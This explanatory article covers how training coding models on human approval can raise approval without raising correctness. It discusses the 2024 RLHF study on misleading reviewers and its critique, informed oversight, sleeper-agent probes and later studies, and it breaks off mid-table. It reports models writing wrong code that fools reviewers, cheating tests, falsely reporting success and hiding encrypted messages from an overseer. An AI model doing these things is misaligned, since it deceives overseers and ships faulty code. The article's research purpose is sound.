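# Training and selecting AI on human judgements of code quality

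## Correct code, approved code and rewarded code

Companies that build AI models for programming rely partly on human judgement to improve the code those models write. People rate code samples, accept or reject suggestions in their editors, and review proposed changes before they go into a product. Companies use these judgements to train new models and to choose between existing ones. But a person can approve a program that does not work, and a model trained on that approval can learn to write code with similar faults.

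A program is correct if it does what its specification requires, whatever anyone thinks of the code. The specification states what the program must do, in ordinary language or in logic. If nobody has written one down, the user's intent takes its place. If a shop wants its customer list sorted and the program silently drops two customers who share a name, the program is wrong, even if everyone who read the code approved of it. Most specifications leave something out, so correctness is less clear-cut in practice than this definition suggests.

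Programmers look for such faults mainly by testing and reading the code. A unit test is a small automatic check that runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for a sorting program might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the program returns 1, 2, 3. Tests are easy to run, but each covers only one input. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of how models benefit from repeated attempts at a problem, warns that unit tests treat a program as a black box and can therefore pass wrong programs and fail right ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) describe a model's solution to the task of returning only the positive numbers from a list. The solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

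In code review, a programmer who wants to change a shared codebase submits the proposed change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it and either approves it or sends it back. The colleague may notice problems that no test covers, such as a misreading of what the user asked for. But reviewers also skim, and some faults are much easier to spot by reading than others. From here on, approval means a reviewer's verdict that a program is correct or good enough to accept. A verifier is anything that returns such a verdict, whether a test suite, a person or another model. Its false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that it accepts.

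### What a training run rewards

In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, bases these scores on people's ratings. A training run needs far more scores than people could supply in real time. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the scores, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

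Coding models get their rewards from several sources at once. In May 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* presented an agent that carries out programming tasks by itself and proposes pull requests for people to review. OpenAI had trained the underlying model, codex-1, to match human style and pull-request preferences, follow instructions precisely, and rerun tests until they passed. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes a method that aims more directly at approval by training a separate model to predict which suggestions users will accept, with the goal of raising the acceptance rate. In 2022 a programmer found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, filtered its suggestions this way, using a small statistical model with 11 inputs. None of the inputs that Cursor lists, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, measures whether the code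 works.

Correctness, approval and reward are thus separate quantities, and any two of them can diverge. Developers want correct code that also has other virtues, such as being easy for colleagues to change later, but they can measure only a proxy, such as approval or the number of tests passed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy as misspecified if it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. The scores themselves can differ as long as the ranking is the same, but a single pair of programs in the wrong order makes the proxy misspecified. The error matters only if training finds that pair.

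Reward can diverge even from approval, which it is meant to represent. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes training the company's coding model on the reactions of real users. The reward included a penalty for edits that users did not want. According to AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026), the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Its rate of editing dropped steeply, although users had not asked for either change. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

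### How approval can rise while correctness stands still

A model trained on approval can gain more of it by writing more correct programs or by writing wrong programs that are harder to reject. An approved program earns the same reward whether or not it is correct.

A hypothetical example shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose that 80 of 100 wrong programs have an obvious fault and 20 have a hidden one, and that a reviewer approves 10% of the first group and 80% of the second. The reviewer then approves 24 wrong programs. If training reverses the mix, so that 20 programs have an obvious fault and 80 have a hidden one, the reviewer approves 66.

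| Kind of fault | Approval rate | Programs before | Approved before | Programs after | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Hidden | 80% | 20 | 16 | 80 | 64 |
| All wrong programs | | 100 | 24 | 100 | 66 |

The reviewer's false positive rate has risen from 24% to 66%, though the reviewer has done nothing differently. Suppose the model also writes 100 correct programs both before and after training, and the reviewer approves 95 of them each time. Overall approval then rises from 60% to about 80%, which would look like progress to anyone watching that number. But half the programs are still wrong, and the correct share of approved programs has fallen from 80% to 59%. This requires no intention to deceive, because hidden faults scored better than obvious ones and training therefore made them more common.

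This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this in monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, describes four mechanisms behind it, following an earlier paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is an imperfect signal, so the highest scorers owe part of their score to luck. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. In adversarial Goodhart, a system manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates causal Goodhart with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no more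 informative. A code reviewer who has learned that careful programmers write thorough comments could make the same error.

Checking a reward on ordinary outputs can miss the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a case with three possible outputs, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before training, the model produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature on which the third output excels, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward looks fine on the two common outputs because it ranks the better one well above the other. But if the model is optimized strongly enough for this reward, it ends up producing the third output, which has the highest reward and the lowest quality.

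In training runs with a reward model, the usual pattern is less abrupt. The *Wasserstein* paper describes how the proxy score keeps rising while a better measure of quality first improves and then declines. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a worse case from legal reasoning. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over roughly 15,000 scored outputs, while the true reward stayed around zero. That proxy targeted surface features of the text, so it did little to reward accuracy. A reviewer who reads the code gives a better signal than such a proxy.

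### Retrying until a reviewer approves

Selection can fill a codebase with wrong but approved programs even when nobody trains on the verdicts. Suppose a model writes a program, a reviewer rejects it, and the model starts afresh, over and over, until something gets through. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, s the approval rate for correct programs and f the approval rate for wrong ones. An attempt is correct and approved with probability ps, and wrong and approved with probability (1−p)f. Otherwise the reviewer rejects it and the loop begins again. Rejected attempts leave nothing behind, so the share of approved programs that are correct is

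ps / (ps + (1−p)f).

If s is 0.95 and f is 0.30, 58% of approved programs are correct when the model gets 30% of its attempts right, and 14% are correct when it gets 5% right. Review multiplies the odds that a program is correct by s/f, which is a little over three here, so it doesn't help much when the model is usually wrong.

The formula does not include the number of retries. Iyengar (2026) proves this result for a single model in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and calls the limit a precision ceiling. Retries do increase how often the loop delivers a program. When p is 5%, the reviewer approves the first attempt about a third of the time, and within ten attempts about 98% of tasks have an approved program, but six out of seven of those programs are wrong.

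The formula assumes that attempts at a given task are independent, so the model does not learn from a rejection, and that the reviewer's s and f stay the same across attempts. It therefore does not cover a model that revises its code in response to comments. The comments may help the model fix the fault, which raises p, or the revision may only make the fault harder to see, which raises f.

Real tasks also differ in difficulty, and retries can then make accepted programs less reliable. Stroebl and colleagues let models resample solutions until they passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and then checked the passing programs against a much larger set of tests. The share of passing programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. Models pass the tests for easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts go to hard problems, on which a passing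 program is more often wrong. When the researchers weighted each wrong acceptance four times as heavily as a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a team which reruns an unreliable check on unchanged code until it passes will fill its accepted set with programs that passed by luck. In the example above, with p at 30%, suppose the reviewer's errors are independent each time and the team accepts a program if the reviewer approves it in any of five reviews. The share of accepted programs that are correct falls from 58% to 34%, close to the 30% the team would have had with no review.

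The rate f also depends on the model that writes the code. Iyengar measured it for HumanEval's original tests across 17 models and found that it rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% of wrong programs for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. But Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. The formula shows how both results can hold. If the tests pass every correct program, a model that is right 10% of the time with f at 1.5% has a correct share of 88% among its passing programs, while one that is right 90% of the time with f at 31% has 97%. The stronger model's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes far fewer of them. A team that measured f for its reviewers on last year's model would still have to measure it again for a new one.

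### The informed oversight problem

Researchers worried about this well before AI models could write useful programs. Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, had proposed building systems that take whatever action a human overseer would rate highly, which depends on the overseer rating actions well. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that being cleverer than the system is not enough to ensure this, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect, a point they credited to Christiano. In their example, a system that learns to write novels could copy an existing novel and reword it by some simple scheme. A person with both books would see the copying at once, but the overseer has only the new one and does not know where to look for the original.

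They used the term "informed oversight" for the task of training a system so that its overseer can assess it accurately. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia entry from the same year, states the difficulty more formally. An agent A produces an output y with true value U(y), and the overseer B gives it a reward B(y). Maximising the reward amounts to maximising the true value only if B(y) estimates U(y) as well as A could. This condition is hard to meet because A may have chosen y using information that B never considers. Suppose the task is to fill in part of a Sudoku so that the rest can still be completed. A solves the whole puzzle and gives B a few of the squares. B can solve Sudokus too, but B's solution may differ from A's, and then B cannot easily tell whether the puzzle can be completed from A's squares.

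In the Sudoku case A could show the full solution, but Taylor and colleagues also describe a case with no such remedy. One system draws pictures of cats, and a second has to make sure that the pictures carry no secret messages to a third party. In an honest picture, the least significant digits of the image data are random. The first system could encrypt a message with the third party's public key and put the result in those digits, where it would look equally random. Without the private key, the overseer has no effective way to tell the two kinds of picture apart, even if it is the more intelligent system, so it cannot give the honest picture a higher reward. Similarly, a programmer might find a constant in an encryption routine that someone either picked at random or derived from a secret that unlocks the encryption. For some routines, the programmer cannot tell which from the number alone.

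A reply beneath the Arbital entry distinguishes the Sudoku case from the cat case. In the Sudoku case there is a short proof that the output is good, and an overseer can reward the agent for supplying it. In the cat case there is no short proof that a picture is good, only a proof that it is bad, which the agent has no reason to provide. Most software faults resemble the cat case, since one failing input proves a program wrong but a thousand successful ones prove little. The problem is milder for software because a reviewer can look for the failing input and sometimes finds it. Christiano suggested having the system produce a report alongside each action to help the overseer judge it, such as a list of the books a story borrows from. Taylor and colleagues thought the idea worth pursuing but could not say what such a report should contain in general, since it would have to expose kinds of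 misbehaviour that nobody had thought of.

### Where optimisation leaves the errors

Ten years later, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applied this worry to a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. The paper argues that the results could be persuasive but wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. One reason it gives is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they do not, so the remaining errors concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them. The paper adds that agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers have no practice in spotting, and that the volume of output may push people to review in a hurry.

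Errors can become concentrated in hidden faults even when training improves the code. If training repaired 60 of the 80 plain faults in the earlier example of 100 wrong programs and changed nothing else, 20 plain faults and 20 hidden ones would remain. The reviewer would approve 2 of the plain faults and 16 of the hidden ones, so 18 wrong programs would get through instead of 24. The false positive rate would still rise from 24% to 45%, because only 40 wrong programs would remain. The rate also rises with the reversed mix in the table, so telling the two cases apart requires a measure of correctness that does not come from the reviewer.

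Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, and give writing code for an experiment as an example of a crisp task. Their argument is mainly about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a system's safety. But they note that work that seems crisp often contains many small judgement calls, which is surely true of programming. They also cite developers' own figures from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are the extreme case because they cannot be passed honestly, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

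### Why approval usually works

Human judgements of code provide useful information, partly because checking work is often easier than doing it. A Sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Someone who could never design a file-compression program can still run one, unpack the result and see whether it matches the original file. Before training shifts the mix, half of the programs submitted to the fairly lax reviewer in the table are correct, compared with 80% of those the reviewer approves.

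It is less clear how strongly one can optimise for reviewers' verdicts before code quality suffers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a high proxy reward does go with real quality early in training, but that this link starts to fail when optimisation reaches unfamiliar kinds of output. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a very simple model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, so that huge ones almost never occur, Goodhart's law is very weak. If huge errors are common enough that the error has a thicker tail than the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the very top scorers. For code, this makes the reviewer's average accuracy a poor guide to how far optimisation can go. It matters more whether training can reach programs, however rare at present, that are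 badly wrong but look excellent.

Deployment offers some protection, because users have to work with the code. Cursor argues that hacks are less likely to get past real users than past a benchmark, because users are trying to get something done, and that each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. That should hold for faults that users run into within minutes, but when a fault surfaces six months later, in a case nobody tried at the time, the reward has long since been given.

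## The 2024 experiment in which training made wrong programs more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this mechanism on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small coding model with a reward that imitated a hurried reviewer, then asked student programmers to judge programs the model had written before and after training. The students approved many more of the programs written after training, but hardly any more of those programs worked. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. A year later, the conference's blog track published a critique that found the training code had cut off part of many problems, which makes it less clear what the experiment measured.

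### A reward that imitated reviewers

The experiment used Deepseek-Coder-7B, an open coding model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The problems came from APPS, a collection of competition-style programming puzzles, each with a description, a reference solution and, on average, 34 unit tests. The model first learned to imitate the reference solutions to 2,148 problems, then was trained with reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems. The experiment compares the model before and after reinforcement learning. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its problem's tests. Passing the tests is still a proxy for correctness, but it is a much stricter check than the evaluators applied.

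Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they designed an automatic reward based on how their evaluators checked programs. In a pilot study, the evaluators relied heavily on simple unit tests of their own. They wrote 2.4 tests per program on average and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The automatic reward therefore gave a program 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the initial model could pass.

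The reward simulated reviewers, so the training used no actual human verdicts on code. The reward was also a weak check, because a program that passed the two tests and failed the other 32 scored the same as a fully correct one.

To justify this substitute, the researchers compared it with the verdicts their evaluators later gave. The correlation was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Verdicts from different evaluators correlated at 0.63, and the evaluators' verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. So the two tests predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as a second evaluator would have.

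That is reasonable support for using the reward as a rough stand-in, but weaker support for the idea that a reward learned from the same people would have gone wrong in the same way. People also reject programs for reasons that two tests cannot detect, such as a line that plainly mishandles an unusual input. A learned reward might have reflected some of those reasons, but it might also have reflected other weaknesses, such as a preference for tidy comments.

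### Ten students with ten minutes per program

The evaluators were ten people experienced in Python, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering. Wen and colleagues had started with 20 and dropped those who submitted chatbot-style answers or wrote careless tests during a practice round. Each evaluator had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. The interface blocked copying to stop them from pasting the code into ChatGPT. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had written a program, and none saw the same problem twice.

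For each program, the evaluators chose one of five levels of confidence that it was correct, from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A correct verdict paid $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong one paid $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" always paid $2. An evaluator torn between the two verdicts would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by choosing "unsure". The evaluators had a good reason to get the verdict right but little reason to report their confidence honestly, and the paper includes a caution about the confidence figures.

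Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely rose. The evaluators' verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time on the initial model's programs and 45.7% of the time on the trained model's, which is not much better than random guessing. Their false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Approval rose by 14.3 points and errors rose by 14.4 points. If correctness stayed the same, practically all of the additional approvals went to wrong programs, because approving more correct programs would have reduced errors.

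Wen and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on QuALITY, a reading task in which a model picks one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. Here they did use learned reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other, a general one, on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. The evaluators had three minutes per question.

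| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluation error, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied, so reduced effort does not explain the programming result. Nine of the ten made more errors after the model was trained, so the effect was not limited to one or two gullible people.

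The result rests on a small sample. The false positive rate covers only problems on which both versions of the model wrote a wrong program, so that the comparison is fair. Of the 250 problems, 200 were ones that both versions got right or both got wrong, in balanced numbers, which leaves about 100 pairs of wrong programs. If each program received one verdict, a rough 95% interval for the rise of 18.3 points runs from about 5 points to 32. The test across the ten evaluators gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The false positive rate fairly clearly rose, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

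### How the wrong programs changed

The initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, although the model had never encountered those tests. The wrong programs also had fewer helper functions (short named pieces of code that do one job) and more tangled control flow, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied on testing instead.

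In one APPS problem, the program must decide whether a list of 1s and −1s can be rearranged so that the numbers between two given positions add up to zero. A correct program only has to check that the stretch has an even length and that the list holds enough of each number to fill half of it. The initial model's program sorted the list and then used a short function called "check", which tested only whether the numbers at the two ends cancelled out. The evaluators could find this mistake by reading a few lines. The trained model's program had no such function and kept a running total inside nested loops. It passed every test the evaluators tried, but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program.

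Another problem asks whether two separate parallel lines can together cover a given set of points. The trained model's program answered "Yes" whenever there were exactly three points, which is wrong if all three lie on one line. The error is in the program's third line of code, where a careful reader could have found it. But a long, convoluted set of conditions follows, and the evaluators wrote three tests instead of reading the code closely. The program passed all three.

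The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. That is an improvement in itself, but fixing only the obvious mistakes also raises the false positive rate, as in the earlier example.

The published examples suggest that some wrong programs improved with training while others got worse. In a problem about counting the words inside and outside parentheses, the program written before training passed none of the full tests. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of them and all four of the evaluator's tests, so it was both more convincing and closer to correct. The study counts each program only as right or wrong, so the rise in the false positive rate combines programs like this one with programs that were harder to read and further from correct. Comparing the average number of tests that wrong programs passed before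 and after training would help separate the two.

### Training on all the tests, and a detector that failed

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model with a reward for passing all of a problem's tests, and evaluators judged the results on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the two-test reward. The evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

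This comparison is more informative than the before-and-after figures because it changes the reward but keeps the same model and problems. It shows that the model could learn to write more correct programs, and that reinforcement learning does not by itself make wrong programs much more convincing. The obvious explanation for the difference is that the two-test reward is weak.

The researchers then tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic had earlier used a probe on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Anthropic trained that probe on the difference between a model's activations for a truthful and an untruthful answer to a question such as whether the model was a helpful AI. Given a flawed program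 and a sound one, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. On the model trained with the two-test reward, probing did little better than chance, even after the researchers switched to a more flexible classifier and kept the best of many settings.

Wen and colleagues concluded that methods which catch deliberately planted deception may miss the unintended kind, which they named "U-Sophistry". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study of invented references, committed in its 2026 preregistration to interpreting a failure of its own probe the same way. A simpler explanation for the 2024 result is that the probe may have had nothing to find. A sleeper agent switches between two behaviours when it recognises a trigger, and a probe can detect that switch. But a model that has only learned to write programs that pass easy tests may have no internal state that marks a program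 as misleading.

### Problems cut off partway through

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally meant to extend the experiment. They reran the reading task with the original code and, as in the original, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But they found that each trained model gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

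The reason was probably missing text. The code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to a few hundred. When the critics used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it judged that more than 86% no longer contained enough to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. The model in training usually lacked the text needed to work out the right answer, and the reward model lacked the text needed to identify it, so training could reward little except persuasive argument.

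They then repaired the setup by giving both models the whole passage and replacing Llama 2, which could not take in such long texts, with the newer Llama 3.1. The model being trained also had to reason before answering, and the reward model got better instructions. Training on the general reward model now raised accuracy from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

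Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up run does not quite support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have been enough to remove that pattern, and the critics did not test which. Their results do show that the original finding on the reading task is fragile and that the missing text kept accuracy from improving.

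The faults on the programming side were milder. The experiment's code limited both the problem descriptions and the model's programs to 384 tokens, or a few dozen lines of code. This truncated roughly a third of the descriptions, and some of the reference solutions in APPS are longer than the limit. The critics suggest that the limit on programs could have pushed the model towards dense code, since an unfinished program fails its tests. They also suggest that missing instructions could have led it to write complicated programs that try to cover every possibility. Either effect would make the code harder to review for reasons unrelated to the reviewers.

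They did not rerun the training on programming problems or repeat the human study for either task. A single run of the repaired reading experiment took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a tight academic budget. For programming, they only checked that the released starting model solved about 35% of the problems, in line with the original paper, and measured how much text the limits removed. They wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect for code.

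### Whether the effect was unintended

The original authors replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong (2025). They described their work as a model organism, a system built with a known flaw so that researchers can study its effects. They said the flaws in the rewards were deliberate. In the reading task, the reward model lacked the passage because people with only a few minutes cannot check a long article. In the programming task, the flaw was that reviewers have little time to write tests. They maintained that they had not intended the model to mislead human evaluators, since they had not prompted it to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such. On the truncation, they said that popular training software often cuts texts short and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

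This answers the criticism of the weak reward better than the criticism that the model wasn't shown the whole problem. A researcher can deliberately choose a weak reward without wanting the model to mislead people, just as a company can pay staff by the number of calls they answer without wanting them to hang up on customers. For code, the researchers also had a reason for the particular weakness they chose, because they had watched how their evaluators tested programs. But a reviewer's lack of time is only a reason to weaken the reward, not to withhold part of the problem from the model.

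The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, which describes its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline built from innocuous practices and contrasts itself with earlier work that had used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". A reward consisting of the two easiest tests out of 34 is fairly brittle. Readers who took the paper as a measurement of what ordinary RLHF does to code drew a stronger conclusion than the design supports. Chandna and colleagues do accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

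### What survives for code

Nobody has disputed the measurements of the human evaluators. They worked blind and put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs as into the earlier ones, but still approved more wrong code. It is still unclear why.

The control run is the best evidence that the truncation does not explain the whole effect. The paper does not state whether this run used the same limits on text length, but it presents the reward as the only change. If the limits were the same, they cannot have produced the whole effect, since it was much smaller when the reward covered all the tests. They could still have made the weak reward more harmful. If a description breaks off just before a rule that matters only for difficult inputs, the model can still pass the two simplest tests but has little chance of passing the rest. The weak reward then trains it to write programs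 that fool a reviewer who tests simple cases.

The finding about readability looks the most doubtful, because helper functions take up tokens, and a cap of 384 tokens favors compact code whether or not a person reads it. Citing this experiment as showing that training on approval teaches models to write obscure programs would be unwise.

The finding about tests is much better supported, though less surprising. The model was rewarded for passing simple tests, the evaluators checked programs with simple tests, and the trained model's programs passed both. The evaluators' tests were new to the model, so it must have learned something general about handling easy inputs. For code, the experiment therefore supports the limited conclusion that training against a weak check can yield wrong programs that also get past people who check in a similar way. The experiment assumes, but does not show, that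 people's real verdicts would be as weak as the two tests if used as the reward.

### Later experiments with weak tests and simulated reviewers

No published study appears to have repeated the whole experiment, from training a model to having people judge its code. Several studies from 2026 cover parts of it.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, comes closest to repeating the training half of the 2024 experiment. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. The reward came from the original tests in one arm, about three per problem, and from a set of about 105 per problem in the other. Everything else stayed the same, and Zhang registered the main comparisons before running them. Zhang then repeated the procedure with two other small models.

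The weak tests did reward wrong code. A detailed audit found that about 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests were really wrong. Most of the others had failed because of defects in the stronger tests or in how the experiment ran them. Yet after 400 training steps the two arms performed almost equally on new problems. The arm with strong tests was ahead by 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75, and both had improved on the starting model. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests did not grow during training, even when it was continued to 800 steps. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong answer. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests.

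This weighs against the 2024 result, in which the strong reward improved correctness and the weak one barely did. It shows that a model can learn about as much from three tests as from a hundred. But it does not contradict the rise in the false positive rate that Wen and colleagues found, because that rate is the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted, while Zhang measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. Suppose a model writes 30 correct programs, 6 wrong ones that pass and 64 that fail, and after training the numbers are 45, 9 and 46. Wrong programs make up 17% of the accepted ones both times, but the false positive rate rises from 9% to 16%.

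The problems differ too. MBPP tasks are short, and a program that handles three ordinary inputs is often right in general. Competition problems leave far more room for a program that works on easy inputs but fails on hard ones, and the 2024 reward used the easiest tests available. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty rewards, distinguishes errors that a model can turn into extra reward from errors that it cannot, which behave much like random noise even if they are systematic. That distinction fits the contrast between MBPP and competition problems. The synthesis also reports that training against judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The student evaluators were right about 69% of the time on the initial model's programs. The 81% and 92% thresholds come from a different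 setup, and pooling several people's verdicts would raise the accuracy, but one student's ten-minute verdict looks like a poor reward by this standard.

Experienced programmers can be weak judges of code even when nobody has optimised it to convince them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found that 86 experienced programmers judged incorrect AI-written assertions (statements of what should be true at some point in a program) with only 49% accuracy.

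Other studies replace the human reviewer with an AI judge that reads code without running it. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had judges choose among 16 candidate programs for each problem, with no training involved. A small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, accepted far more programs than passed the unit tests, and a larger model from the same family overrated them less but still substantially. Llama-3.1-8B went from rejecting too many programs to accepting too many when the researchers changed its instructions from strict to lenient. Selection alone can therefore produce the gap between approval and correctness, but the gap depends so heavily on how the instructions are worded that a simulated reviewer is an unreliable substitute for a person.

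*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) compared a model trained on an AI judge's approval with one trained on the results of running the code. When Fetanat generated new answers, about 67% of those from the judge-trained model were not valid Python, and the judge approved 61% of those invalid answers. The model trained on tests also produced 63% invalid answers, though in an earlier run both models had produced invalid code less than 1% of the time. The cause is unknown and may lie in how the trained models were saved or loaded, so the study is no evidence that approval-based training corrupts code. It does show that a judge that only reads code can approve programs that don't run, whereas the students in the 2024 experiment could run a program and would have seen immediately that it crashed.

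### The rerun that would settle it

Wen and colleagues released their trained coding model publicly on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so other researchers could easily run a first check. They could take only the problems whose full descriptions fit within 384 tokens and ask new evaluators to judge the programs from before and after training. If the false positive rate rose just as much on these problems, missing instructions could not be the direct cause. The check would not be decisive, however, because behaviour the model learned from truncated problems during training could still be raising the rate.

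A decisive test would have to repeat the training with the same model and problems. It would need four runs, combining each reward (the two simplest tests, or all of them) with each text limit (the original 384 tokens, or enough room for every problem and solution). Evaluators would judge the programs without knowing which run had produced them. If the two-test reward still made wrong programs more convincing when nothing was cut off, and the full tests did not, the weak reward would be responsible. If the effect disappeared once the model had the whole problem, the programming result, like the reading result, would not have held up. The same runs would also show whether the text limit causes the loss of readability.

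A fifth run would address the remaining assumption by using a reward model trained on reviewers' actual verdicts on code. Only that run would test RLHF in the ordinary sense, and it would need many more human judgements than the original study collected.

The human evaluation would also have to be larger. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise half as big as the original, evaluators would need to judge about 430 wrong programs from each of the two models being compared. At nine minutes per program, that is about 130 hours of reviewing, close to the 150 hours the original study took for both of its tasks.

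## How often paid developers find the fault, alone and with a critic model

The students in the 2024 experiment misjudged about three programs in ten even before training had changed the model. Working developers do better on simple questions of correctness, but they often miss security faults, and they are confident whether they are right or wrong. In 2024 OpenAI tried to improve such judgements with a critic model, a model trained to point out faults in another model's output. People who worked with the critic wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone. But when OpenAI asked people to pick the correct program from a pair, and used tests to check their answers, the critic made no clear difference.

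### Choosing the better of two programs

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 software developers compare pairs of programs. Two-thirds had a computer science degree, and nearly all had more than two years of programming experience. Three developers judged each pair and the majority decided, with a tie earning half a point.

The pairs covered correctness, efficiency and security. For correctness, one program was a human-written reference solution to a short exercise, and the other was a model's attempt that had failed a thorough set of tests. For efficiency, the researchers counted the instructions the processor carried out to run each program. For security, they took programs that an automatic analyser had flagged as vulnerable, then had GPT-4o rewrite them until the analyser no longer flagged them.

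The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. Guessing would score 50%. A tie counts as half a point, which makes these scores hard to compare, so the table separates ties from right and wrong choices.

| Property | Score | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right when they chose | "Very high" confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% | 31.8% |
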